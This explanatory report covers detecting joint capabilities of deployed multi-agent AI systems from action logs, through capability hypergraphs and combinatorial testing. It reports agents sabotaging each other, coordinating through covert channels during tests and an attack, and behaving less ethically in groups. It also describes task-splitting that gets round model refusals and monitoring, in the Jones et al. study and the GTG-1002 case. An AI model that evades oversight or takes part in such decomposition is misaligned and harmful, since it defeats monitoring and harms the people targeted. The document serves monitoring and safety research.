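# Detecting rare joint capabilities in deployed multi-agent systems from action logs

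## Agents, joint capabilities and action logs

A joint capability is something a group of AI agents can do together but no member can do alone. Developers mostly test agents one at a time before release, so the first evidence of a joint capability may appear in an action log, the stored record of what agents did in deployment. An action log contains the agents' tool calls with their arguments and results, the messages they sent, and the times and identities associated with each. Searching these logs for joint capabilities involves computer security, AI evaluation and, because the relevant cases are rare, statistics.

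### Agents and tool calls

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda discussed by more than 100 conference participants, defines an AI agent as an AI that can, with little or no human oversight, make plans to achieve goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its environment. Most current agents run on a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how such an agent is built. Software called a harness runs the model in a loop: the model plans a step, acts, observes what happened and plans again. Other software, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, files and memory.

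The model acts by making tool calls. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models do this by producing a structured request, which contains a tool's name and a set of arguments. Other software always carries out the operation, such as a database query or a file write, and returns the result to the conversation, where the model reads it before choosing the next step. Action logs are possible because every action passes through ordinary software that can keep a copy. A developer's own application runs most tools, but Anthropic's servers run others, such as web search, so the record of a single agent's work may start out in two places.

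Two running copies of the same model count as two agents. Each has its own context, meaning the instructions, messages and results it works from, and the two can act differently.

### How agents come to work together

Reid and colleagues call a system multi-agent if one agent can affect what another does or knows. This effect can come through a structured request, a message in plain language, or a file that both agents read and write.

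The most orderly arrangement has an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task among sub-agents and collects their results. Coding assistants do this when they start several workers on parallel sub-tasks. The orchestrator can treat a sub-agent much like any other tool, sending it a prompt and getting back a response. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents already work together efficiently in this way. They have more trouble dealing with one another as long-lived peers.

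Peer agents share a workspace, and none of them has to be in charge. In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich describes one such experiment, the AI Village. Its organisers gave agents a shared goal, memory files and individual virtual computers, and let them communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. Peers may also start out unaware of each other. Anthropic set three copies of a model to work on the same server and told each to rewrite its software in a different programming language, without mentioning the others. The copies soon noticed the interference, took it for deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging each other's work. In a milder case, Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that organisations rarely connected agents by design, but that assistants working for different employees could run into each other through documents,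 calendars and codebases.

Finally, agents with no prior connection can meet in a shared environment that no single party controls. Reid and colleagues point out that when a customer sends an agent to talk to a company's support agent, the company becomes part of a multi-agent system that it only partly controls. The company may still believe that its agent talks only to human customers. Agents can also meet through public infrastructure. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that during security tests by the UK AI Security Institute, instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated also found their own communication channel during their attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

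### Capability and propensity

A capability is what a system can do if it tries, while a propensity is what it tends to do. For one family of dangerous capabilities, the *Singapore Consensus* describes propensity as "how often and why" AI systems use them.

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, treat both as dispositions, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass on a shelf is fragile even though nothing is breaking it, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. They write the probability of a behaviour *v* as

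*p*(*v* | π, θ)

where θ stands for the properties of the system and π for the features of its situation. Some features in π make the behaviour harder, such as the number of digits in a sum or the complexity of a chain of software exploits. A capability is a disposition whose probability varies with those demands. Other features change the incentive, such as a prompt that presents a harmful act as justified, or signs that somebody is watching, and a propensity varies with these. A system can score high on one and low on the other. An agent that could delete a company's database in one command may never do so in years of work.

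Since *p* is a probability, "can" and "cannot" mean that *p* is high or very low under stated conditions. For an agent, those conditions include its tools and permissions. A language model may write excellent web pages but be unable to publish them because its harness has no publishing tool. Joint capabilities depend on what agents can do as deployed, with the access they have.

### A joint capability in a small example

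Suppose a clinic runs two agents. The records agent can read private patient records and save notes in a shared folder. The web agent can read that folder and post to the clinic's public site. Neither agent can publish a patient's record alone, because the records agent cannot post and the web agent has no access to records. Together they can publish one if the records agent copies it into the folder and the web agent posts it. If the clinic removes the folder and there is no other channel, the joint capability disappears, although each agent keeps the abilities it contributed.

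*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal sufficient coalition as a set of participants who can bring about an outcome together, but not if any member is removed. In the clinic, the only such coalition for publishing a record is {records agent, web agent}. An outcome is a joint capability of a group when the group contains at least one sufficient coalition and no member can bring about the outcome alone. *AuthorityLens* applies the idea to authority, meaning what a system's rules allow. Capability is broader, because it also covers what an agent has the skill to do and what it can do by getting round the rules.

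If the clinic adds a second web agent, the records agent can form a minimal coalition with either web agent, and publishing still takes two agents. If the clinic adds an administrator agent with both kinds of access, that agent can publish alone, as a coalition of one. Publishing is then no longer a joint capability of the whole group, though it is still a joint capability of the original pair. So a claim that a joint capability exists means little unless it specifies the group.

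A single agent may lack the access a task needs, as in the clinic, or the skill. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of three narrow systems that respectively plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Together they could form an automated cycle of testing and revision able to design dangerous compounds well beyond the reach of any one of them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes agents that pass each task to whichever of them has the best skills or tools for it, and that break up or share a task when none is good enough alone. Businesses ordinarily combine agents for the same reason, and most joint capabilities are harmless. Some are safeguards, as in Chen and colleagues' example of a bank where one participant can only request a payment and another can only approve it, so that paying a client takes both. For the dangerous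 case, *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) gives a formal proof that two agents can reach a forbidden capability by combining even when neither can reach it alone.

"If it tries" is hard to apply to a group, since there may be no single agent that tries. A workable reading is that some set of instructions and messages to the members would reliably produce the result, even if no member aims at it. For example, the records agent might save a patient's file to the folder for a doctor, and the web agent might have orders to post whatever appears there.

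A group does not have a joint capability just because its members together hold all the parts. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options. The evidence that all four shared favoured the wrong option, and individual members held the decisive facts. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a correct majority in about 85% of episodes, and groups of the other models did so in 17 to 36%. Much of the knowledge needed for the right answer never affected the vote. An investigator who adds up the members' abilities will therefore sometimes predict a capability that the group does not reliably have.

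### What is easily mistaken for one

One agent with more time can look like a more capable system, because it can make more attempts, check its work and recover from errors. It may achieve in ten hours what it could not in ten minutes. A fair test of whether a group has a joint capability therefore gives a single member the group's whole budget, rather than comparing the group with one member on a short run. The clinic example still counts as a joint capability under this test, because the records agent has no tool for posting, however long it runs. The exception is if the agent finds a way round its restrictions, which would mean that it was capable of publishing alone.

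Many agents doing the same task in parallel raise a similar problem. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes emergent behaviour, which a system shows but none of its parts do, from accumulation. An example of accumulation is a hundred records agents that read records faster than one agent would but still publish none of them.

It is harder to tell whether real results show a joint capability. Anthropic had 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects while sharing a forum, and compared them with independent agents that were each assigned a separate part of the code. With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), while the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, so the group found about three times as many per token. But roughly half of the group's finds were outside the core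 code to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents, and within the core code the two methods performed comparably. Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared on both lists, which may be because the two sets of agents searched different places. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of a joint capability, though Anthropic expects specialisation and coordination to prove better in future.

Anderson doubts that the result carries over to real attacks. Attackers who work in parallel get more done before defenders respond, and an agent that tells another which kind of flaw to look for may help the pair link flaws that neither would have linked alone. The second mechanism would be a full joint capability. Whether the first is one depends on the time limit in the task. One patient agent may be able to break into a network, but breaking in before the morning shift may take fifty. A claim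 of joint capability therefore can't be tested unless it includes a time limit along with the task.

A joint capability can also be confused with a group's tendency to behave worse without being able to do more. Anderson cites work by Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did as a single agent. Suppose that the clinic had two administrator agents, each with access to both the records and the site, and that each refused to publish records when working alone but did so after the other had argued for it. The interaction would have caused a serious failure, but by changing the agents' propensity, since either could have published the records from the start. The remedy would differ too, because cutting the link between the administrators would remove only a bad influence, while the records agent and the web agent would lose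 a capability if their link were cut.

### Used and unused capabilities

An action log records what agents did, so it can contain direct evidence only of capabilities they used. Voudouris and colleagues stress that a capability may never be fully realised, and a system may be able to do something dangerous that no ethical test would reveal.

If the clinic's log shows a patient's record moving from the records agent to the folder and from there to the public site, then the records agent and the web agent can publish records as a pair, though the log may not show whether one of them could have done it alone. A year of logs without such a sequence is much weaker evidence that they can't. The web agent may not read the folder, which would make publication impossible, or the agents may be able to publish records but never have received an instruction that led them to do so. How often a sequence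 appears in a log depends on capability, propensity and opportunity together, so we can't tell from a count of zero which of them was missing.

The log may still hold indirect evidence. Suppose the records agent once saved the clinic's new opening hours in the folder and the web agent posted them. Nothing private was published, but the route from the records agent to the site evidently works, and the same log shows that the records agent opens patient files every day. Voudouris and colleagues recommend this kind of inference for behaviour that is too dangerous to elicit. They suggest measuring the system on harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolating from the results, but they say that finding such tasks is the main scientific difficulty. For example, the web agent might post opening hours but refuse anything that looked like a medical file. The clinic therefore has a good reason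 to run a controlled test.

### What "rare" means

A trace is the part of an action log that records one run of one agent, in order. A linked group is a set of traces that an investigator has joined because the runs exchanged messages, shared files or accounts, or acted on the same object. "Rare" means that very few linked groups, out of very many, contain the dangerous sequence. If a company supplied the two agents to thousands of clinics, and ten linked groups in a million showed a patient's record reaching a public site, the base rate would be one in 100,000.

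Every clinic with the same two agents and the same folder may have the capability all the time, even though its use is rare. The individual steps are also common. Records agents read records and web agents post pages all day, so monitoring either step alone would constantly raise alarms, nearly all of them false. The ten cases differ in that a particular piece of text passed from the first step to the second, which shows only when somebody reads the two traces together.

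The *Singapore Consensus* lists monitoring collections of deployed agents as one of its research priorities, so that defenders can detect coordinated misuse and shut it down. Reid and colleagues explain that the records make this hard because investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of actions after the fact, and some outcomes have no single point of failure to find. The question is how well someone with the action logs of many deployed agents can identify the few groups that did together what no member could do alone, and show that the combination was necessary. These groups include any that used combinations nobody had thought to list. A further question is how much reassurance to take from a search that finds nothing.

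## How separate abilities combine into a new one

Predicting a joint capability requires a precise account of how the members' abilities combine. Cosimo Spera proposed one in *Safety is Non-Compositional* in March 2026. Spera's model represents abilities as points linked by combination rules. Each rule specifies a set of abilities that, when all present, yield a further ability. A diagram of the model shows each rule as an arrow with several starting points, which mathematicians call a hyperedge. Spera calls the whole diagram a capability hypergraph.

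### Abilities, rules and closure

The clinic with its records agent and web agent needs six abilities:

- *r*: read patient records (records agent)
- *s*: save files in the shared folder (records agent)
- *g*: get files from the shared folder (web agent)
- *w*: write to the public site (web agent)
- *h*: hand a patient's record to the web agent (nobody, at the start)
- *f*: publish a patient's record (nobody, at the start)

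Two rules connect them. The hand-over rule is {*r*, *s*, *g*} → *h*, and the publishing rule is {*h*, *w*} → *f*.

The closure of a set of abilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is the set obtained by starting with *A* and applying the rules until they add nothing new. More exactly, it is the smallest set that contains *A* and the result of every rule whose preconditions it contains.

Spera computes the closure with counters. Each rule gets a counter that starts at its number of preconditions. The program puts the starting abilities on a list and takes them off one at a time. For each ability it lowers the counter of every rule that needs that ability, and when a counter reaches zero the program adds the rule's result to the list, unless it has already reached it. For the two agents together, the run goes like this:

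| Ability taken | Hand-over counter | Publishing counter | Added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 3 | 2 | *r*, *s*, *g*, *w* |
| *r* | 2 | 2 | |
| *s* | 1 | 2 | |
| *g* | 0 | 2 | *h* |
| *w* | 0 | 1 | |
| *h* | 0 | 0 | *f* |
| *f* | 0 | 0 | |

Together, the two agents start with {*r*, *s*, *g*, *w*}, whose closure is all six abilities. The records agent alone starts with {*r*, *s*}. Its hand-over counter stops at 1, so it gains no new abilities. The web agent alone starts with {*g*, *w*}. Its counters stop at 2 and 1, so it gains none either. Publishing a record is therefore a joint capability of the pair.

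Each ability enters the list at most once, and each counter falls at most as many times as its rule has preconditions. With *n* abilities, *m* rules and at most *k* preconditions per rule, the running time is therefore O(*n* + *mk*). For 10,000 abilities and 50,000 rules with up to five preconditions each, that is about 260,000 steps. A program that rechecked every rule after every change could need 2.5 billion steps.

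The run also gives the sequence of rules that produced *f*, here the hand-over rule followed by the publishing rule. Spera calls this sequence a derivation certificate. Anyone can check it by replaying the rules in order, and an investigator can use it as a list of events to look for in the logs.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) shows that the closure is the same as the set of conclusions that follow from simple if-then rules called Horn clauses, which database researchers have studied for decades. This lets us check claims about capability hypergraphs against a large older literature, and several of Spera's claims fail that check.

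### How two safe sets make an unsafe one

Call some abilities forbidden. A set of abilities is safe if its closure contains no forbidden ability. Spera's main theorem states that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, and the proof needs only three abilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, with *f* forbidden and a single rule:

{*u*₁, *u*₂} → *f*

The rule needs both *u*₁ and *u*₂, so the closure of {*u*₁} is {*u*₁} and the closure of {*u*₂} is {*u*₂}. Neither closure contains *f*, so each set is safe on its own. But the closure of {*u*₁, *u*₂} is {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, so the combined set is not safe.

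Separate abilities can't combine into a new one if every rule has a single precondition. Each ability in the closure of a union is then reached by a chain of rules from one starting ability. That starting ability came from one of the two sets, so that set could have reached the same ability alone. The closure of the union is therefore the union of the two closures, and if neither contains *f*, the closure of the union doesn't either.

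An ordinary diagram of single arrows can also represent the combination, using an extra point that means "*u*₁ and *u*₂ are both present". Spera accepts this but argues that the extra point is not an ability of any part of the system. Whoever evaluates the diagram must also remember to wait for both arrows into that point, which brings back the rule with two preconditions.

The theorem is easy to prove, and Spera notes in the follow-up that it holds for any system of rules with joint preconditions. It shows that testers cannot infer the safety of a group from the safety of its members. It does not show whether a particular deployment contains such a rule.

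### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. With *f* forbidden, the clinic has three: {*f*}, {*h*, *w*} and {*r*, *s*, *g*, *w*}. The set {*f*} counts because any set that contains a forbidden ability is already unsafe. Only {*r*, *s*, *g*, *w*} consists entirely of abilities that the clinic's agents start with.

Adding abilities never shrinks a closure. Every subset of a safe set is therefore safe, and a set is unsafe exactly when it contains a minimal unsafe set. Spera's test for a coalition of agents follows from this. It pools the members' abilities and checks whether the pool contains a minimal unsafe set. If it does, and no single member's closure contains a forbidden ability, then the forbidden ability in the pool's closure is a joint capability of the coalition.

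A minimal unsafe set is a set of abilities, while the minimal sufficient coalitions of Chen and colleagues are sets of agents, so the two can differ in size. The clinic's minimal unsafe set, for example, has four abilities spread over two agents. *Safety as Computation* (2026) calculates that a forbidden rule with *k* preconditions creates at least 2^(*k*−1) − 1 pairs of sets that are unsafe together. These are the ways to divide the preconditions between two agents, and each agent is safe alone as long as no smaller subset of the preconditions is already unsafe. The clinic's four abilities can therefore be divided between two agents in seven ways. If four agents held one ability each, every pair and every group of three would be safe, and only a test of all four would find the problem.

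The program can answer the coalition test's yes-or-no question by computing the closure of the pooled abilities, which takes linear time. It does not need a list of minimal unsafe sets, which may be enormous. The list is more useful for deciding which abilities to keep apart and for scanning live logs for combinations already known to be dangerous.

### The near-miss frontier

An auditor may also want to know which abilities a system is close to gaining. Spera defines the near-miss frontier as the abilities that would each complete a rule missing exactly one part. Suppose the clinic has only the records agent, with {*r*, *s*}. The hand-over rule lacks only *g*, so *g* is on the frontier. If the clinic grants *g*, the closure grows to {*r*, *s*, *g*, *h*}, and the publishing rule then lacks only *w*.

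Spera uses two versions of the frontier. The broader one would include *w* at this point. The narrower one excludes *w* because it leaves out any ability that would make the system unsafe. Spera designed the narrower version to suggest abilities that a system could safely acquire. Someone watching for danger would want exactly the entries it leaves out.

The narrower frontier is part of what Spera calls the safe audit surface. The surface also includes the harmless abilities the system already reaches through joint rules, and a list of further abilities ranked by how much each would add to the closure. Spera claims the surface is complete, meaning that every ability the system can safely acquire either appears on it or follows from something that does. The proof depends on a "first-step lemma", according to which any safe addition that enlarges the closure must be on the near-miss frontier.

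The lemma is false. The web agent has the abilities {*g*, *w*}. The hand-over rule needs two more, *r* and *s*. The publishing rule needs only *h*, but adding *h* would lead directly to *f*, so the narrower frontier excludes *h* and is empty. Yet the clinic can safely add *r*, which makes the closure {*g*, *w*, *r*}. The proof wrongly assumes that the closure can grow only if a rule fires. Here it grew only because the clinic added *r*.

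The gap matters because the clinic could add *r* and then *s*, making publishing possible, although neither ability was on the original system's frontier. The ranked list does not reliably fill the gap because it does not count forbidden abilities, so *r*, *s* and *h* each add one and would rank below any other ability that adds two. A better warning would count how many members of each minimal unsafe set are still missing, which is two in this case. The coalition test is unaffected because it computes the closure of the abilities present and would report *f* as soon as the system had both *r* and *s*.

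Spera also claims that gains in the closure are submodular, meaning that they have diminishing returns, so an addition never enlarges the closure of a larger set by more than it enlarges the closure of a smaller set inside it. The three-ability example refutes this too. Adding *u*₂ to the empty set enlarges the closure by one, from nothing to {*u*₂}, but adding it to {*u*₁} enlarges the closure by two, because *f* is added as well. Joint rules produce increasing returns, which is why they are a problem for safety. Spera's proof applies a theorem about rank functions to the size of the closure in any closure system, but the example is a closure system in which the claim fails. *Safety as Computation* repeats the error.

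A greedy search, which repeatedly picks whichever single ability adds most, can fall short of the minimum that Spera derives from submodularity, which is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible gain. Suppose that two tools together unlock ten further abilities but neither unlocks anything alone, while each of two other tools unlocks one ability by itself. With a budget of two, the greedy search takes the two independently useful tools and gains four abilities, counting the tools themselves, while the best choice gains twelve. An auditor who looked for the most consequential additions one at a time would therefore miss the pair that unlocks ten abilities.

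### What is easy to compute and what is hard

A fast test can determine whether a set *B* is a minimal unsafe set. It is one if cl(*B*) contains a forbidden ability and removing any one member leaves a set whose closure contains none. Smaller subsets need no separate check, because each lies inside one of the sets already tested and is safe if that set is. The test takes |*B*| + 1 closure computations, or five for {*r*, *s*, *g*, *w*}. Spera, however, says the problem is coNP-complete, which would mean that no fast general method exists unless P = NP, an equality that most computer scientists think is false.

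The problem can therefore be coNP-complete only if P = NP. Spera's proof starts from the task of checking whether a given hitting set (a set containing at least one element from each set in a collection) is minimal, and assumes that this task is hard. But it can also be done quickly, by the same method of removing elements in turn. Spera repeats the coNP-completeness claim in the follow-up.

The correction helps an investigator who already suspects a combination, since a program can quickly check whether the model requires every part of it. A program can also easily find one minimal unsafe set inside an unsafe group. It goes through the abilities once and discards each one whose removal leaves the rest unsafe, until only a minimal set remains.

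Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take very long because there may be so many. If a forbidden result needs 20 parts and the agents can get each part from either of two tools, more than a million different sets of 20 tools can produce it. *Unique key Horn functions* (Bérczi, Boros et al., 2020) gives a method that limits the time between one answer and the next. It lists minimal keys, the smallest starting sets whose closure contains every ability. Minimal unsafe sets become minimal keys if we add rules by which each forbidden ability yields every other ability.

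Bérczi and colleagues' method takes a known minimal set, replaces one member with the preconditions of a rule that produces it, and removes any members no longer needed. In the clinic, {*f*} becomes {*h*, *w*}, and replacing *h* then gives {*r*, *s*, *g*, *w*}. They prove that repeating this reaches every minimal set, and that the time between successive sets grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The guarantee applies when the listed sets can include intermediate abilities such as *h*. If the sets may contain only abilities that agents start with, Spera's construction shows that the task can be as hard as listing all minimal hitting sets, which Spera describes as a central open problem in database theory.

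Finding the smallest unsafe set is hard in a stricter sense. {*f*} is a trivial answer because it has one member, so suppose again that only starting abilities count. Spera's construction then turns the question into finding the smallest hitting set. *Faster algorithms to enumerate hypergraph transversals* (2015) recounts that this is one of the 21 problems Richard Karp proved NP-complete in 1972. Under a standard conjecture, no method does substantially better in the worst case than trying every subset. Bérczi and colleagues show that even getting close to the smallest key is hard, again under a conjecture. An auditor can still search all sets of two or three abilities in a system of moderate size, but finding no dangerous set that small does not rule out one with eight abilities.

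### How common joint dependencies are

Spera also looked for conjunctive dependencies in 900 trajectories from two public datasets published in 2023. Each trajectory records one agent's actions on a task that uses several tools. A program marked a trajectory as containing a conjunctive dependency if some step needed several earlier results together, as when a tool needs both a customer's account number and the current price list. It marked 383 trajectories, or 42.6% (95% confidence interval, 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

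Spera checked the labelling on a hand-labelled sample of 10%, and reports agreement between annotators of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That is high, but the program could still count too many or too few dependencies even when the annotators agree with each other. Spera acknowledges this and planned to repeat the study on two more datasets with independent labels, but had no results from them. The TaskBench rate is somewhat better supported, because that dataset came with its own labels for which steps depend on which.

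These are ordinary task dependencies, not evidence of danger. They don't show joint capabilities either, because one agent may hold all the tools involved. The figure supports the more modest conclusion that rules with several preconditions are common in tool use, so a model that allows only single preconditions would misdescribe a large share of tasks. Confusingly, in the follow-up Spera gives the same 42.6% as a share of sessions in a telecoms deployment with twelve abilities.

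Spera also compared planning programs on the 383 trajectories, counting a violation when a planner treated a step as available before all its preconditions were in place. On a subset where parallel branches finished at different times, a planner that followed a fixed workflow committed violations in 38.2% of cases, and one that used a diagram of single arrows did so in 21.4%. The hypergraph planner never did. As Spera says, this follows from its design, so the result only confirms that the program works as intended. The other two rates measure planning mistakes, not how often agents combine to do harm.

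### What the model leaves out

A capability hypergraph treats each ability as present or absent, so *w* must be one or the other even if the web agent posts nine notices in ten but fails on long documents. The coalition test also assumes that members pool their abilities perfectly, but Anthropic's groups of four agents often failed to pool the facts they held. A forbidden ability in the closure is therefore best treated as a reason to test the agents.

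The model also treats abilities as permanent and ignores the order of events. Suppose the web agent lost its access to the folder in March and the records agent gained permission to save there in April. A closure computed from everything the agents could do that year would contain *f*, though no file could have passed between them. Computing a separate closure for each month would avoid this false alarm but could miss a real capability. If the records agent saved a file in March and then lost its access, and the web agent gained access in April, the file would still be in the folder, but no single month's closure would contain *f*.

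*Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026) describes a way to handle such cases when there is a record of actions. Each fact is labelled with the interval during which it held, so "the file is in the folder, from 10 March" is a separate point from the same fact in another period. Each action creates a rule that leads from the intervals in force just before it to any new facts it produced. When a fact stops being true, its interval closes, but nothing already derived has to be withdrawn, and the ordinary closure calculation still works. The rules describe only actions that took place, so an investigator who wants to know what the agents could have done has to supply the other rules separately.

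Adding an ability never shrinks a closure, so the model cannot represent an ability that makes a system safer. If the clinic added a third agent that inspected each post and blocked patient records, *f* would remain in the closure, even if the new agent worked perfectly. An auditor would have to represent the safeguard by deleting or changing the publishing rule. The model can, however, represent a threshold such as "any three of these five credentials" as ten rules with three preconditions each.

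The model also leaves out cost, time and quantity. Fifty agents with the same ability count as one, even when a deadline makes the number matter. Above all, somebody has to know the rules. If nobody has written down that shared folders can carry patient records, the program will report the clinic as safe. The program cannot distinguish a system without dangerous combinations from one whose dangerous combinations are missing from the rules, which is why it is worth trying to learn rules from logs.

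### Adding probabilities

A natural extension is to give each rule a probability of firing and calculate how likely *f* is to be in the closure. If the hand-over rule fires with probability 0.1 and the publishing rule independently with probability 0.9, the clinic's agents publish a record with probability 0.09. This probability means little without the number of attempts it covers, because a rule that fires on average once in a hundred attempts is almost certain to fire at least once in a thousand.

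The calculation is harder when several routes lead to the same result. Suppose the web agent can also publish through the clinic's newsletter, again with probability 0.9 once it has the record. Both routes depend on the same hand-over, so the probability that the record is published by at least one of them is 0.1 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.099. Treating the routes as independent gives 1 − 0.91², or about 0.17, nearly double the correct value.

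Spera says the calculation takes polynomial time when rules fire independently. This is true if routes share no earlier steps, but not in general. Feng, Fu and Guo (2026), in *Approximating two-terminal network reliability*, study networks whose links work independently with known probabilities. Such a network is a hypergraph in which every rule has one precondition. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that even in this special case, computing the exact probability of reaching one point from another is #P-complete, so an efficient exact method is very unlikely.

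An approximation is often good enough, and Feng and colleagues prove that an efficient one exists for networks. For *n* points and *m* links, their method estimates the probability to within a relative error ε in time roughly proportional to *nm*/ε². It does not cover rules with several preconditions, which are the rules that produce joint capabilities. For those, an investigator can run simulations that decide at random which rules fire and compute the closure, then count how often *f* appears. Each run takes little compute, but the number of runs needed grows as the probability shrinks. If *f* appears once in 100,000 runs, observing it a hundred times takes about ten million runs.

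## Why testing before release misses combinations

Safe agents can form an unsafe group, so a developer might test groups as well, but there are many combinations of tools to test. Fifty tools make 1,225 pairs, 19,600 sets of three and 230,300 sets of four. The clinic's two agents needed four abilities to publish a patient's record, so a tester who stopped at sets of three would have missed the problem.

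Those figures count only which tools are present. Agents can call four tools in 24 orders, which makes about 5.5 million sequences. If any of three models might operate each tool, the total is nearly 450 million. The number of possible prompts has no natural limit, and agents from other companies may join in, including some built after testing.

The number of sets is only part of the difficulty. If the combination rules are already written down, a program can compute the closure of every set of four in minutes. Tests on real agents are slower. At ten minutes each, one run per set would take more than four years of agent time, but a large developer could run two thousand tests at once and finish within a day. Full coverage is impossible in practice because the tests would also have to cover different orders, prompts and outside agents. Each set would also need many runs to detect a group that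 succeeds only once in ten tries.

### Covering arrays

Software testers had the same problem long before agents existed, and they found a partial answer. Every test of a program gives a value to all of its options at once, so one test can check many combinations. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), in *Combinatorial Software Testing*, give the example of an application that must work on two operating systems, two makes of processor and two internet protocols. There are eight configurations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of values:

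| Test | Processor | Protocol | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intel | IPv4 | Linux |
| 2 | Intel | IPv6 | Windows |
| 3 | AMD | IPv4 | Windows |
| 4 | AMD | IPv6 | Linux |

Any two columns of the table contain all four possible pairings, but some sets of three values, such as Intel, IPv4 and Windows, never appear. The table is a two-way covering array. A *t*-way covering array contains every combination of values for every choice of *t* options.

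Covering all small combinations of settings takes far fewer tests than covering every configuration, and the difference grows quickly as options are added. Ten on-off options have 1,024 configurations, but 13 tests cover all their three-way combinations. Twenty controls with ten settings each have 10²⁰ configurations, but 180 tests cover all pairs of settings.

In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) estimate how many tests would cover every combination of settings for any four of the twenty controls. There are 4,845 ways to choose four controls, and each choice has 10,000 possible settings, which makes 48,450,000 combinations. Each test covers 4,845 of them, so 10,000 tests would be enough if no test repeated a combination. Some repetition is unavoidable, so they estimate that about 20,000 are needed. In general, covering every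 combination of *t* options with *v* values each takes at least *v*ᵗ tests, and the number grows only with the logarithm of the total number of options. Adding tools therefore requires few extra tests, but each increase of one in *t* multiplies the minimum by *v*.

Whether a small *t* is enough depends on how many conditions real faults need. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Among 109 medical device recalls with enough detail to analyse, testing all pairs of conditions would have caught 97% of the flaws. The most complex flaw needed four conditions: the patient had taken a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. In a web browser and a web server, no failure needed more than six conditions.

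NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency where Kuhn works, reports that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors. The data are biased because they include only failures that somebody triggered and reported, so a fault that needs nine conditions could go unnoticed for years. NIST partly answers this with studies in which four-way to six-way tests found every fault that exhaustive testing found, but exhaustive testing is practical only for small systems. NIST does not guarantee that combinatorial testing will find all defects.

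The guarantee is much weaker for agents. In the 2004 paper, Kuhn and colleagues limit it to software whose options have few distinct values and whose behaviour does not depend on complex sequences of events. Testers usually handle a continuous quantity, such as a temperature, by dividing it into ranges and assuming that all values in a range have the same effect. Nobody knows how to divide plain-language instructions in this way. The order of events also matters for agents. For example, the clinic's web agent finds nothing to post if it checks the folder before the records agent saves the file.

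Agents that have four tools may also never use them together, whereas a fault in ordinary software usually appears when its conditions hold together. A single test with all fifty tools switched on makes all 230,300 sets of four available, but it shows only what the agents happened to do in that run. A covering array can still help a tester decide which agents, tools, models and channels to combine, but someone also has to devise a task for each test that leads the agents to try the combination.

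### Pairs of models that look safe alone

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) measures a risk that single-model tests miss. It considers an adversary with access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that accepts them but lacks the skill to carry them out. The adversary splits a harmful task, giving only the difficult, harmless parts to the capable model and the rest to the weaker one. The capable model never breaks its rules, so the adversary doesn't need to defeat its safeguards.

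They compared each pair with two alternatives. In one, a single model attempted the whole task in one request. In the other, a single model did all the parts of the split task, which guards against the possibility that splitting helps by itself. These are the results for three of the pairs:

| Task | Better result by either model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Working code with a deliberate security flaw | 3.3% | 42.7% |
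| Explicit images in unrealistic settings | 2.0% | 30.0% |
| Scripts for hacking | 10.8% | 21.5% |

The pair in the top row was Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, and other pairs gained less. The open model Mixtral wrote the flawed code 25.3% of the time alone and 24.3% with Claude 3 Haiku, so that pairing added nothing. The combination also did better in a further experiment on manipulative tweets, but both the users and their reactions were simulated.

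These results may fit the definition of a joint capability only if refusing a task counts as being unable to do it. The Claude models nearly always refused to write the flawed code, so their failures don't show that they lacked the skill. Claude 3 Opus may already have been capable of the whole task. Jones and colleagues call a model safe if it fails at the task for any reason, and they did not try every known way of breaking the models' refusals. For an adversary who can't break them, the pair still provides something that neither model does alone.

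GPT-4 graded the code and another model wrote the programming problems, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, but the jump from about 3% to 43% is probably too large for grading errors to explain. The models are now old, but success generally rose when Jones and colleagues replaced either model with a stronger one, which suggests that better models have not solved the problem.

The results of testing one model at a time can become outdated even if that model never changes, because another developer's new release can change what the old model makes possible. Jones and colleagues recommend that developers test models in combination, and keep doing so for as long as a model is in use. Testing combinations is expensive. Their experiment on flawed code covered only eight models and one way of splitting the task, but it produced 12,000 outputs, too many for them to pay experts to label.

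A developer may also see only part of the combination, because an adversary can run an open model on a private computer. The capable model's developer then has a record of only harmless requests. Monitoring can also fail when one company has all the pieces. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002, whose campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, had Claude split an espionage operation into harmless-looking subtasks and passed them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the operation from the subtasks.

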